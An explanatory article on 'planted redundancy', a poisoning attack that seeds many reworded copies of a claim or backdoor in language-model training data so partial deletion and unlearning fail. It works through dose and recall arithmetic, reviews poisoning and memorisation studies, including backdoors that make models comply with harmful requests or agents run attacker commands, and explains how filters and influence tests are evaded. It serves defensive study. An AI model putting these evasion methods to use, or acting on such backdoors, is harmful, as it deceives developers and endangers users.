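# Planted Redundancy: Seeding Copies in Training Data to Defeat Deletion and Capability Removal

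## What the attack is and what it tries to defeat

Planted redundancy is an attack on the training data of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker puts many differently worded texts with the same content in places where AI developers gather text for training. The attacker does this so that if a developer finds and deletes some of the texts, the others may be enough to keep the content in the model.

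Suppose an attacker wants models to say that Ilse Varnholt, a chemist who never existed, invented the first waterproof glue. The attacker writes 300 pages that state this, each worded differently, and spreads them over 40 websites. A developer collects all 300 along with billions of ordinary pages and trains a model on them. After someone notices the hoax, investigators find 250 of the pages and the developer deletes those, but the other 50 stay in the training data.

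The investigators found 83% of the planted pages, a share known as their recall. Whether that is enough depends on the dose, which is the number of poisoned documents (texts that an attacker writes or alters to change what a model learns) a model must train on before it learns the planted content. If the attacker plants N pages and the dose is d, the defender must find more than N − d pages to leave fewer than d, which means a recall above 1 − d/N. If 50 pages are enough to teach a model about Varnholt, the investigators narrowly failed. Had the attacker planted 600 pages, they would have needed a recall above about 92%. This calculation simplifies by treating the dose as a sharp threshold that does not depend on the rest of the corpus, but it gives a fair idea of how much extra pages help an attacker.

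### How text enters a model and how developers take it out

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer trains it on billions or trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's numerical weights so that the tokens that came next in the text become a little more probable. Later stages, such as instruction tuning, use much smaller sets of example questions and answers to turn the model into an assistant. The weights contain no record of which page each fact came from, so a developer who wants to remove the model's knowledge of Varnholt cannot find an entry for her and delete it.

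*Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), published by the European Data Protection Board, a body of Europe's privacy regulators, describes how developers collect web text. Developers choose their sources, copy the data, and clean it, which includes removing duplicates and stray page code. They then drop low-quality material and store the rest in a usable format.

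Content can be removed at three points, the first of which is filtering before training. Ordinary filters discard a lot of text even though they aren't looking for an attack. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a planted web comment would reach a training corpus. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planted comments on such pages. About 72% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the format, language and quality rules used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Combining the three rates, a planted comment would get through on 0.13% of pages. Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated text, made no difference to survival. Rewording the text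 doesn't reliably remove planted content either. When Graf and colleagues put planted opinions through automatic rewriting of the kind some developers use to make synthetic training text, about two thirds of the claims kept their meaning.

The second point is retraining from scratch, the usual standard for complete deletion. The training set D consists of the forget set F, which holds the data to remove, and the retain set R, which holds everything else. The developer discards the old model and trains a new one on R alone. For a large model, this is too expensive to do for every request. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, give that expense as the reason researchers look for ways to edit the existing model.

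Researchers call such editing, the third point, unlearning. It changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for a much stricter use of the word. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. They therefore define exact unlearning as producing the same probability distribution over models as retraining on R would, and approximate unlearning as coming within a stated distance of that distribution. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), exact unlearning is computationally infeasible for large language models. Even SISA training, which splits the data into parts so that a deletion affects only some of them, requires too much computation at that scale. Practical methods therefore only approximate exact unlearning. One of the most common,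 gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget set to make those texts less probable.

Under the strict definition, the developer in the Varnholt case can meet the formal standard and still leave the hoax intact. The 250 discovered pages go into F, and the 50 undiscovered ones stay in R. If 50 pages are enough to teach the claim, a model retrained on R still credits Varnholt with the glue, and so does a model that has unlearned F perfectly. To get rid of the hoax, the developer must target the content itself. This is capability removal, which means making a model unable to do something, or ignorant of a subject, by changing its data, training or weights. A model retrained on R is the wrong comparison for that goal. The right one is a model trained on none of the 300 pages, which the developer cannot build without finding them all.

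### Why people want content removed

Privacy law creates the clearest duty to delete. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right, on certain grounds, to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists these grounds in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. They include cases where the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, where the person has withdrawn consent and no other lawful basis exists, and where the processing was unlawful. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board described this right as one of the most frequently exercised in the GDPR. Varnholt is fictional and cannot invoke Article 17, but a real person could if someone had planted 300 pages about them.

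How far the duty extends to a trained model is less settled. The EDPB's draft guidelines, whose public consultation closed on 30 October 2026, address this for sensitive data, such as health information or political opinions, that a developer scraped unintentionally. They call for the developer to delete the data from the dataset as soon as it is identified and to put output filters on the finished system, though these filters remove nothing from the weights. They treat unlearning as a possible alternative to filters or retraining if the algorithms can one day guarantee deletion.

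Copyright is another source of demands, and Yoon and colleagues cite lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta among the pressures behind unlearning research. Safety is a third. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, a removal is successful when the model answers fewer questions correctly. Developers may also want to repair a model after an attack. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports an experiment on text-summarising models in which 10% of the data was poisoned. Gradient ascent on the poisoned samples that a detector had flagged undid nearly 85% of the damage on average, across nine models and six datasets. This kind of repair relies on the detector finding the poisoned samples, and planted redundancy is an attempt to leave some undetected.

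### What the attacker can do and what the defender can see

Studies of poisoning differ in how much power they give the attacker. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker with only ordinary web access, who can post text but cannot choose which pages a developer will crawl and never sees the training code, the corpus or the weights. The Varnholt attacker needs control of pages on 40 sites, which is well within reach of an organised campaign such as the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin news sites. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, assume a still stronger attacker, who can place a fixed number of documents directly in the training data. Their results therefore apply to poison that has already got through the crawl and the filters.

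Knowing the filters helps the attacker a good deal. The attacker in Graf and colleagues' study can run any filter that a developer has released. Projects with open data, such as the Olmo models, publish their sources and tools, so an attacker can learn in advance how the pipeline treats a given text. The attacker has to guess if a company keeps its pipeline private. Graf and colleagues say that other pipelines may give different inclusion rates from the one they measured.

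The defender can see the text of the corpus, usually the addresses the pages came from, and the model's behaviour, but not the attacker's list of pages. A developer that has found 250 pages about Varnholt cannot tell whether the attacker planted 251 or 300, so it cannot compute the recall that determines whether the deletion worked. The defender does benefit from moving second. As Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to commit to the poisoned samples before the defender studies the data and the trained model and adapts.

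### Three aims

The attack's simplest aim is to keep a fact or a capability in the model. The developer can test for a fact by asking about it in many ways. A capability, such as competence in some branch of chemistry, is harder to test for because it draws on many facts and the model may reach the same answer in several ways.

An attacker may instead want to keep a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly and colleagues trained models to write normally until they met a trigger phrase and then produce gibberish. 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this at every model size they tried. A developer who deletes most of the poison and retrains will find it hard to check whether the backdoor is gone. Without knowing the trigger, they can run every usual test, see nothing wrong, and still have a backdoored model.

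The last aim is to make an honest deletion look like a failure. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on image classifiers. The attacker adds copies of some training images to the dataset, asks the model's owner to delete the copies, and then accuses the owner of not deleting them. To measure what the model retained after deletion, the researchers put the same trigger in the originals and the copies. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked 99.98% of the time before deletion and 99.96% after the owner retrained the model from scratch without the copies.

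Ye and colleagues call this a failure of retraining, but it is better described as a trap in the deletion request. Retraining did exactly what was requested, and the model still learned the trigger from the originals, which remained in the training data. The accusation of dishonesty would be false, but an outsider with only the trigger test could not know that. A test without triggers gave much weaker evidence for the accusation. The retrained model classified 72.2% of the deleted images correctly, down from 85.8%, compared with 67.8% for images it had never seen.

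Exact copies are easy to catch, and Ye and colleagues assume that an owner who catches them will refuse the request. They also made altered copies that look different but produce similar internal features in a neural network, and these got past a deduplication check. The closest equivalent in text is a paraphrase, which keeps the meaning but shares little or no wording with the original, rather than a near-duplicate, which shares most of it. This comparison between images and text is an analogy, so the 99.96% figure is not a forecast for language models.

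A related family of attacks depends on deletion succeeding. Liu and colleagues describe attackers who plant poison together with harmless-looking data that cancels its effect, then ask the owner to delete the harmless-looking data. Once the owner complies, the poison starts to work. Planted redundancy instead depends on the owner deleting too little.

### Planted and natural redundancy

Training corpora already contain many unplanned copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito et al., 2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. Well-known works are repeated in less obvious ways. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah et al., 2026) found passages matching the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one of the corpora used to train the Olmo models. Five-word matches covered 94.2%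 of the song, and 25-word matches covered 56.4%. Lines from the song also appear on the web in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich.

A developer asked to suppress the song has the same problem as one searching for Varnholt, because both must first work out which documents belong in the forget set. For each of six models, Jha and colleagues picked 50 songs and books, used keyword search to find matching text in a pretraining corpus, and ran an unlearning method on that text. The number of passages the models could reproduce from those works fell by 21.4% on average, but it fell by 23.4% for works they had not targeted. Popular content is so mixed with the content around it that keyword search did not make the unlearning selective.

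Planted content should be easier to delete in one respect. If a hoax is about an invented chemist, the developer can delete every page that mentions her without losing any honest sources. The pages also share an origin, which natural copies mostly do not, and a provenance audit (an examination of where a corpus's documents came from and which of them share an origin) could look for that. But planted pages are harder to find by searching for their wording, because the attacker has deliberately varied it, whereas a search for a song's words will find many of the pages that quote it. An attacker can also plant a false claim about a famous person instead of an invented one. The poisoned pages then sit among thousands of genuine ones, and as with the song, the developer can't delete every page on the subject without losing genuine ones.

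### Which links of the chain researchers have tested

The Varnholt attack works only if the pages get into the corpus, the model learns from them, the developer deletes some but not all of them, and the remaining pages keep the content in the model after retraining or unlearning. No published study appears to have tested that whole sequence in pretraining.

Graf and colleagues come closest. They estimated how many comments reach a corpus, and also pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Each run used 40 short question-and-answer pairs that gave different reasons for the same preference. When these pairs made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of held-out comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Most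 of the effect was gone after instruction tuning, when the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%.

The design also differs from planting 300 separate rewordings. Even at the lowest poisoning rate tested, 0.001%, the largest model was trained on about half a million poisoned tokens. To reach that total, the 40 pairs of roughly forty words each must have been repeated a couple of hundred times. Graf and colleagues did not post anything on live websites, for good ethical reasons, and they did not delete any of the poison and retrain.

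Souly and colleagues worked with larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, but started with the poison already in the corpus and did not test its deletion either. They say they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack, because they did not check whether the backdoors survive realistic later training. Ye and colleagues tested deletion in image classifiers when copies of the deleted data remained. Jha and colleagues tested unlearning in language models when scattered copies remained, but those copies occurred naturally.

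Work on hostile uses of unlearning in language models is recent. In April 2026, *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* stated that no earlier work had studied malicious unlearning attacks on large reasoning models. The review of such attacks in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (November 2026) covers poisoning, backdoors and duplicated data, but describes no experiment that pretrains a language model on scattered rewordings and then deletes some of them.

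## How scattered rewordings add up in a trained model

The 50 pages left in the Varnholt case can teach the model the hoax only if training combines their effects, even though no two of them share a sentence. Whether training does this depends on how a single page changes the model's weights.

### What one page does to the weights

After each batch, the training program moves the weights a short way along the gradient, the direction that raises the probability of the batch's text fastest. Let k be a page in the batch, q any other piece of text, and ℓ the log-probability that the model gives to a text. After a step of size η along the gradient of ℓ(k), the log-probability of q changes by roughly

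Δℓ(q) ≈ η ∇ℓ(k) · ∇ℓ(q)

The product on the right is positive when the weight changes that help the model predict k also help it predict q. Suppose k is a passage saying that the first waterproof glue came out of Ilse Varnholt's laboratory, and q is a sentence naming her as its inventor. The product should be positive, since predicting either text requires the model to connect the same name with the same glue. Training on k therefore makes q a little more probable, even though q was not in the batch. Each further page about Varnholt strengthens this connection again, while a phrase found on only one page is reinforced only once. The formula leaves out momentum, which in real training spreads the effect of one batch over the next few dozen steps.

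Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked this step by step. They resumed the pretraining of partly trained Olmo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and added passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars. They inserted some passages ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart, others ten times with new wording each time, and others only once. After every step, they measured the probability the model gave to the final phrase of various test sentences. Some test sentences came straight from the passage, some reworded it, and some required the model to combine several of its statements.

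The probability of every test sentence jumped after each exposure, then sank until the next one. Verbatim sentences gained most, and sentences that combined statements gained least. The model therefore learns a fact through many small gains, each partly lost before the next. The gain per exposure was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. It did not grow with the amount of earlier training, from about 170 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, so a partly trained model seems to learn about as much from a planted page as a nearly finished one.

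### Exact repeats

Researchers first measured this accumulation on text that recurs word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, studied the GPT-Neo family, whose models have up to 6 billion parameters and were trained on a public corpus. They gave each model a passage from its training text and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The sequences they tested occurred between 2 and about 900 times in the corpus.

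Each doubling of the number of repeats added about the same number of percentage points to the share of sequences a model could recite. In rare cases, models recited text that occurred only a few times. A model ten times as large recited 19 percentage points more. The largest model recited 33% of the sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt, so a developer who tests with short prompts will miss much of what a model has stored.

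Under a log-linear trend, deleting only some of the copies can leave most of their effect in place. If the effect is close to zero at one copy and grows with the logarithm of the count, 50 copies have ln 50 / ln 300, or about 69%, of the effect of 300. Deleting five sixths of the copies would then remove less than a third of the effect. This estimate is rough because Carlini and colleagues compared different strings that happened to recur at different rates, and the strings that recur most may also be easier to learn. They also measured recitation, which is not the goal of an attacker who rewords every page.

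### Copies with some of the words changed

An author concerned about copyright can hide odd sequences of text in their work and later test whether a model has trained on them. The test needs many repeats, but deduplication removes exact ones. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) therefore asked whether near-duplicates, or altered copies, would work instead.

They took 100 such sequences, each 100 tokens long, put ten copies of each into public-domain books, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. Then they tried to distinguish these sequences from 100 similar ones the model had never seen, using only the probabilities the model assigned to them. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen sequence is ranked as more likely to have been seen than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ten exact copies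 gave an AUC of 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each of the altered copies lowered it only to 0.87, and replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68. A single copy gave 0.59, so even heavily altered versions strengthened the model's memory of the original.

An expanded version, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), covers four models from different developers and replaces AUC with a more useful measure, the effect of an altered copy relative to an exact one. The researchers continued pretraining each model with different numbers of exact copies and measured the resulting AUC. They then worked out how many exact copies would produce the same AUC as a set of altered ones, and divided that number by the size of the set. A result of 1 means that an altered copy has as much effect as an exact one, and 0 means that it has none.

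The abstract says that altered copies count for "as much as 0.8" of an exact one. That is roughly the upper end for light edits, and the value falls quickly from there. These are the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

| What changed in each 100-token copy | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| Blocks reordered so that 10% of token pairs swap order | about 0.53 |
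| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

The low values for paraphrases suggest that this kind of memory depends more on shared words than on shared meaning. Paraphrases that kept more four-token runs from the original were worth more. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random, which wrecks the sense of the passage, was still worth 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases. When Shilov and colleagues replaced ten tokens with plausible words instead of random ones, the value rose only from 0.54 to 0.65.

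On these figures, 50 surviving paraphrases would make one particular string as familiar to the model as 7 to 17 exact copies would. This may understate how useful paraphrases are to someone planting a hoax about Varnholt, who needs the model to learn the claim, not the wording of page 112. The models were also small, and Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch may rely more on meaning.

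The altered copies in these experiments resemble a lot of ordinary text. In SlimPajama, a public corpus whose makers had already removed near-identical documents, sequences that occurred 1,000 times had on average another 3,000 versions with up to about 10% of their tokens edited. A common source is template text, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which differ mainly in the name and a few figures. A developer who treats clusters of similar text as a sign of attack will therefore flag many harmless documents.

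### Why rewording makes a fact usable

The attacker cares whether the model answers questions with the planted claim, and rewording makes this more likely. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained small models on the biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the pretraining data but who appeared in none of the fine-tuning questions.

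With one biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. With five differently worded biographies per person, they answered 41%, and when the sentence order also varied, they answered 96.6%. A larger model trained on the single biographies for 1,350 passes still could not answer questions about people outside the fine-tuning set.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity at different points in a biography. With a single biography per person, a classifier could rarely identify the employer until the model reached the words just before it. The model had learned a chain in which a certain birth date, followed by a certain university, leads to a certain employer. That is enough to recite the text, but not to answer a question that gives only the person's name. After training on five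 reworded and reordered versions, the classifiers could read nearly all six facts from the model's activity as soon as it had processed the name. The model could no longer rely on the chain because what came before each fact kept changing. Reordering alone produced much of this effect. Training on five shuffled versions of the same six sentences, with no rewording, brought accuracy to 70%.

Rewording planted pages hides them from a search for matching text and also helps the model learn what they say. Some data owners use the same effect to check whether a model has trained on their text, by planting fictitious facts in it as watermarks.

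Two other results from Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the gain from rewording may be smaller in a real corpus. When they mixed questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining, models that saw only one biography per person answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, and extra wordings made little difference. Web text also contains questions, though far fewer than their mix did. They also found that varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, made facts about everyone else easier to retrieve. The web has plenty of varied writing about real chemists, so a model might answer questions about Varnholt even if the wording of her pages varied little.

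### How fast planted facts fade

A model also has to keep what it has learned until training ends. Chang and colleagues measured the fraction of the total gain that remained t steps after the last exposure had taken full effect. It fell in a straight line against the logarithm of t, so going from 10 steps to 100 cost the model about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. They call this a power law, though the equation they fit is logarithmic:

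change in the fraction kept ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

The constant a measures how fast the model forgets. In the 7-billion model after 500 billion tokens of training, a was 0.25 for verbatim test sentences when the model had seen identical copies of the passage and 0.21 when it had seen reworded ones. For reworded test sentences, a was 0.25 and 0.23. Across three stages of training and three kinds of test sentence, the model forgot paraphrased facts more slowly in seven of nine comparisons, equally fast in one and faster in one. Identical copies produced bigger initial jumps, but the two groups were at a similar level about 2,000 steps into the experiment. Paraphrases thus did about as well as exact copies, much better than in the mosaic memory tests. The difference makes sense, since Chang and colleagues were testing for the fact as well as the string.

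If forgetting works like this, the interval between exposures to a fact matters. Chang and colleagues hypothesize a "learnability threshold", an interval beyond which the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long training continues. They suggest this explains why models know little about obscure subjects, and they expect the threshold to vary from fact to fact. Larger training batches, which are normal at big developers, slowed forgetting and so should lengthen the threshold.

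If the hypothesis is right, partial deletion is more likely to work against planted redundancy than the log-linear trend suggests. Deleting 250 of 300 pages makes the average gap between exposures six times longer. If the old gap was below the threshold and the new one is above it, the hoax disappears from the retrained model even though 50 pages remain.

### The experiment behind the idea of a dose

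The best evidence on how many documents an attacker needs comes from the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, who tested a fixed number of documents. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more text as corpora grow, and large models would be comparatively safe.

They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model therefore trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. For each of these eight set-ups, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72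 models.

The attack was scored by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, when the rise at the end of training was above 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The backdoor also took hold at a similar point in training across model sizes, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

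This backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, so the minimum number needed lies somewhere in that range. Nobody has published a finer measurement, although people often quote 250 as the number of documents it takes to poison a model.

Souly and colleagues' results bear on deletion, although they deleted nothing. Retraining from scratch on a corpus that still contains 250 of 500 poisoned documents is much like training on one where the attacker planted only 250, as long as the remaining documents are typical of the full set. A defender who removes 50% of the poisoned documents would therefore retrain the backdoor into the model. If the defender removes 80%, 100 documents remain, and the retrained model should be free of the backdoor.

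In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested another backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and again success depended largely on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. But when each batch contained more poisoned samples, the attack needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that success depends on how many separate updates include poisoned samples. If so, scattering pages helps the attacker, because in a large shuffled corpus nearly every poisoned page lands in a different batch.

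Souly and colleagues then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The German backdoor, which had worked almost every time, slowly weakened. The speed depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in, but they decline to explain the pattern because they had only three cases to compare.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, where the researchers planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

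### Count or share

Other experiments find that corpus size does matter. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions up to 256 times each, and chose at random which texts to repeat and how often. A text's difficulty therefore doesn't affect how many copies it gets, as it can with naturally repeated strings. For the same number of copies, models remembered the inserted text less well when the corpus was larger. In additional runs, they inserted the texts only during certain phases of training and found that models can forget a text that stops appearing in the training data. They recommend that developers dilute sensitive data in a larger corpus and place it early in training. In Phantom Transfer, another poisoning attack,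 success likewise followed the percentage of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples.

The difference in content probably explains more of the disagreement than model size does. Almost nothing in ordinary text contradicts or overwrites a rule about a trigger phrase, while an invented person's birthday has to compete with millions of other names and dates. Model size could still matter, because Souly and colleagues mostly used their larger corpora to train larger models, which gain more from each exposure, and this could cancel out the dilution. But they also varied the corpus fourfold at a fixed model size and saw little change, whereas Wei and colleagues varied it fivefold and saw a clear one. The studies also measure success differently, and a backdoor that scores 200 when 50 is enough can weaken considerably and still count as a success.

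A hoax about a chemist is closer to Wei and colleagues' biographies than to a gibberish trigger, so the developer in the Varnholt case has some reason to hope that a bigger corpus will help. It is hard to say how much, because real corpora are far outside the range of both studies. Meta's Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment. In a corpus of that size, 300 pages about Varnholt would appear once every 50 billion tokens on average, and 50 pages once every 300 billion. The 250 documents that poisoned the 13-billion-parameter model appeared about once every billion tokens.

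### Larger doses for harder behaviour

Producing gibberish and switching to German are simple behaviours to learn, and Souly and colleagues ask whether more complex behaviour would need more data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, provide the most direct evidence so far on this question. They pretrained models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text containing poisoned documents. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor is meant to make the agent run the attacker's command when a trigger appears. The attacker controls at most 0.1% of the corpus and knows nothing about the later training.

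Their main design resembles planted redundancy in form. Each document states the same rule in ordinary prose, but the subjects and styles vary widely. When these documents made up 0.1% of the corpus and the trigger was a common kind of file path, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The backdoor worked equally well with file paths that were not in the poison, so the models had learned a general rule rather than a list of strings. Documents that acted out the behaviour in sample conversations, instead of stating the rule, reached only 3.2% in the largest model. These results fit Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied statements produce knowledge a model can use in a new setting, which here was a chat format absent from the poison.

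The attack was much weaker when the trigger was a rare string, and Hu and colleagues used this version to test smaller amounts of poison. At 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the comparison run succeeded on 20.0% of prompts. Success fell to 0.8% with about 50,000 documents and was 1.4% with 2,500. They ran each of the smaller amounts only once and attribute the higher rate at 2,500 to chance. The backdoor therefore rarely worked with 2,500 documents, even with 32 attempts at each prompt, although Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents for gibberish.

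Complexity may not be the whole reason, because Hu and colleagues tested their agents after three further stages of clean training, while Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining. Still, a defender should not assume that 250 documents are enough for any behaviour an attacker might want, or that a few thousand are harmless. An agent that follows an attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts is a serious problem for a company that runs it millions of times.

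No comparable figure exists for facts. Chang and colleagues raised the probability that a model assigned to invented facts by showing it each one ten times, but much of the gain then faded. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on hundreds of passes through a corpus that contained only biographies. Neither experiment shows how many differently worded pages about Varnholt, scattered through trillions of tokens, would make a finished chatbot name her as the inventor of waterproof glue. The number probably depends on what else the corpus contains. No genuine pages would contradict a hoax about an invented chemist, but a false claim about a famous chemist would have to outweigh thousands of true ones.

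A capability is even harder to treat as a single dose. The attacker would have to get enough of its component facts and procedures past the defender for the model to use them together. Some of these parts would be easier to relearn than others because the rest of the corpus covers related subjects. The N − d calculation would then need a separate d for each part, and no published experiment has measured those values.

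## How much planted text can survive: the view from robust statistics

When planted content does have a single dose, the recall calculation from the Varnholt case also gives the number of documents, N, that an attacker must plant. If the dose is d and the defender's recall is r, about N(1 − r) documents survive, so the attacker needs

N ≥ d / (1 − r)

Suppose d = 250, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. If the defender catches 98% of the planted documents, a recall that researchers have reported for filters covering a whole subject, the attacker must plant 12,500 for 250 to survive. At 99.9%, the attacker must plant 250,000, twenty times as many, so the last few percentage points of recall matter a great deal to the defender.

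Chance makes the threshold slightly inexact. If the filter misses each document independently, the number of survivors from 12,500 has a standard deviation of about 16, and the attacker has roughly even odds of getting at least 250 through. Planting 14,200 documents raises those odds to about 98%.

The assumption of independence matters much more. A filter's recall depends on the documents as well as the filter, and the developer usually measures it on ordinary text about the subject, which the attacker's text may not resemble at all. Suppose a filter catches 98% of ordinary documents but only 40% of those in some unusual style. An attacker who knows this and writes only in that style needs 250 / 0.6, or about 417 documents, instead of 12,500. If the filter misses the style altogether, the attacker needs only 250, the same number as with no filter.

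Misses can also come in blocks. Suppose the attacker puts 5,000 documents on 20 websites, 250 on each, and the defender either finds a whole site or misses it, with a 2% chance of missing each one. On average, 100 documents survive, well below the dose of 250. But the chance of missing at least one site is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and one missed site leaves a full dose. If the defender instead missed each document independently with the same 2% chance, there would be practically no chance of 250 surviving.

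Correlated misses also distort the usual estimate of how much a search has overlooked. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing a first catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch carry marks. A developer could do the same with two searches for pages about Ilse Varnholt. If the first finds 250 pages and the second finds 200, of which 167 were also in the first, then the first search found an estimated 83.5% of the pages, which puts the total at about 300. But if there are 50 pages of a kind that both searches miss, the second search may find nothing new. The estimated total is then 250, and the developer wrongly concludes that the first search found every page.

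### The mean, the median and the breakdown point

Robust statistics is the study of how to draw conclusions from partly corrupted data. It often starts from a contamination model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. In this model, a share 1 − c of the data comes from the distribution of interest, and the remaining share c comes from a distribution that an adversary chooses freely. The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad data that lets the adversary push the estimate as far as they like.

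Suppose eleven reference books date an invention to eleven different years, from 1901 to 1911. The mean and the median are both 1906. If someone changes the last date to 12911, the mean jumps to 2906 and the median stays at 1906. A single bad value can push the mean anywhere, so the mean's breakdown point is zero in a large sample. An adversary has to control six of the eleven books to do the same to the median, whose breakdown point is one half.

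Ordinary training is closer to the mean, because it adds up every document's effect on the weights. A defender might therefore hope for a training method that works more like the median and ignores a small minority of bad documents. Planted documents are a small minority, making up 0.00016% of the training tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest model.

That share is misleading because most of the corpus is irrelevant to the planted content. Every page that mentions Varnholt comes from the attacker, so c is 100% for claims about what she invented. It is also 100% for a backdoor whose trigger appears in no genuine text. A median over the relevant documents would return what the attacker wrote. A median would help more against a false claim about a famous chemist, because many genuine pages contradict it.

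Many guarantees in this field also concern average performance. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reviews earlier methods that keep a classifier's overall accuracy high despite poisoning, if the clean data meets certain assumptions. A model that answers millions of questions correctly can meet such a guarantee and still get Varnholt wrong.

### Why testing one document at a time finds nothing

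A developer can look for the documents behind a suspicious answer by testing how the model would change without each one. This test fails when the documents are redundant. Suppose an attacker plants ten copies of a claim and the model needs only three to learn it. If the developer deletes any one copy and retrains, nine remain and the model still makes the claim, so the test identifies none of the ten. To remove the claim, the developer has to delete at least eight copies together.

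Real training has no such sharp threshold, but the problem remains. Under the logarithmic trend that Carlini and colleagues found for exact repeats, deleting one of 300 copies would remove about 0.06% of their combined effect. Random variation between training runs would hide a change that small.

Retraining once per document takes far too much computation, so researchers use influence functions, which use the model's gradients to estimate how it would change if one example were removed. Group influence is the effect of removing several examples together. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) uses it to look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a text classifier's prediction. It approximates a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members. This is reasonable when the examples act more or less separately, but each of the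 ten copies has an effect of zero on its own, so the estimated effect of removing all ten is also zero.

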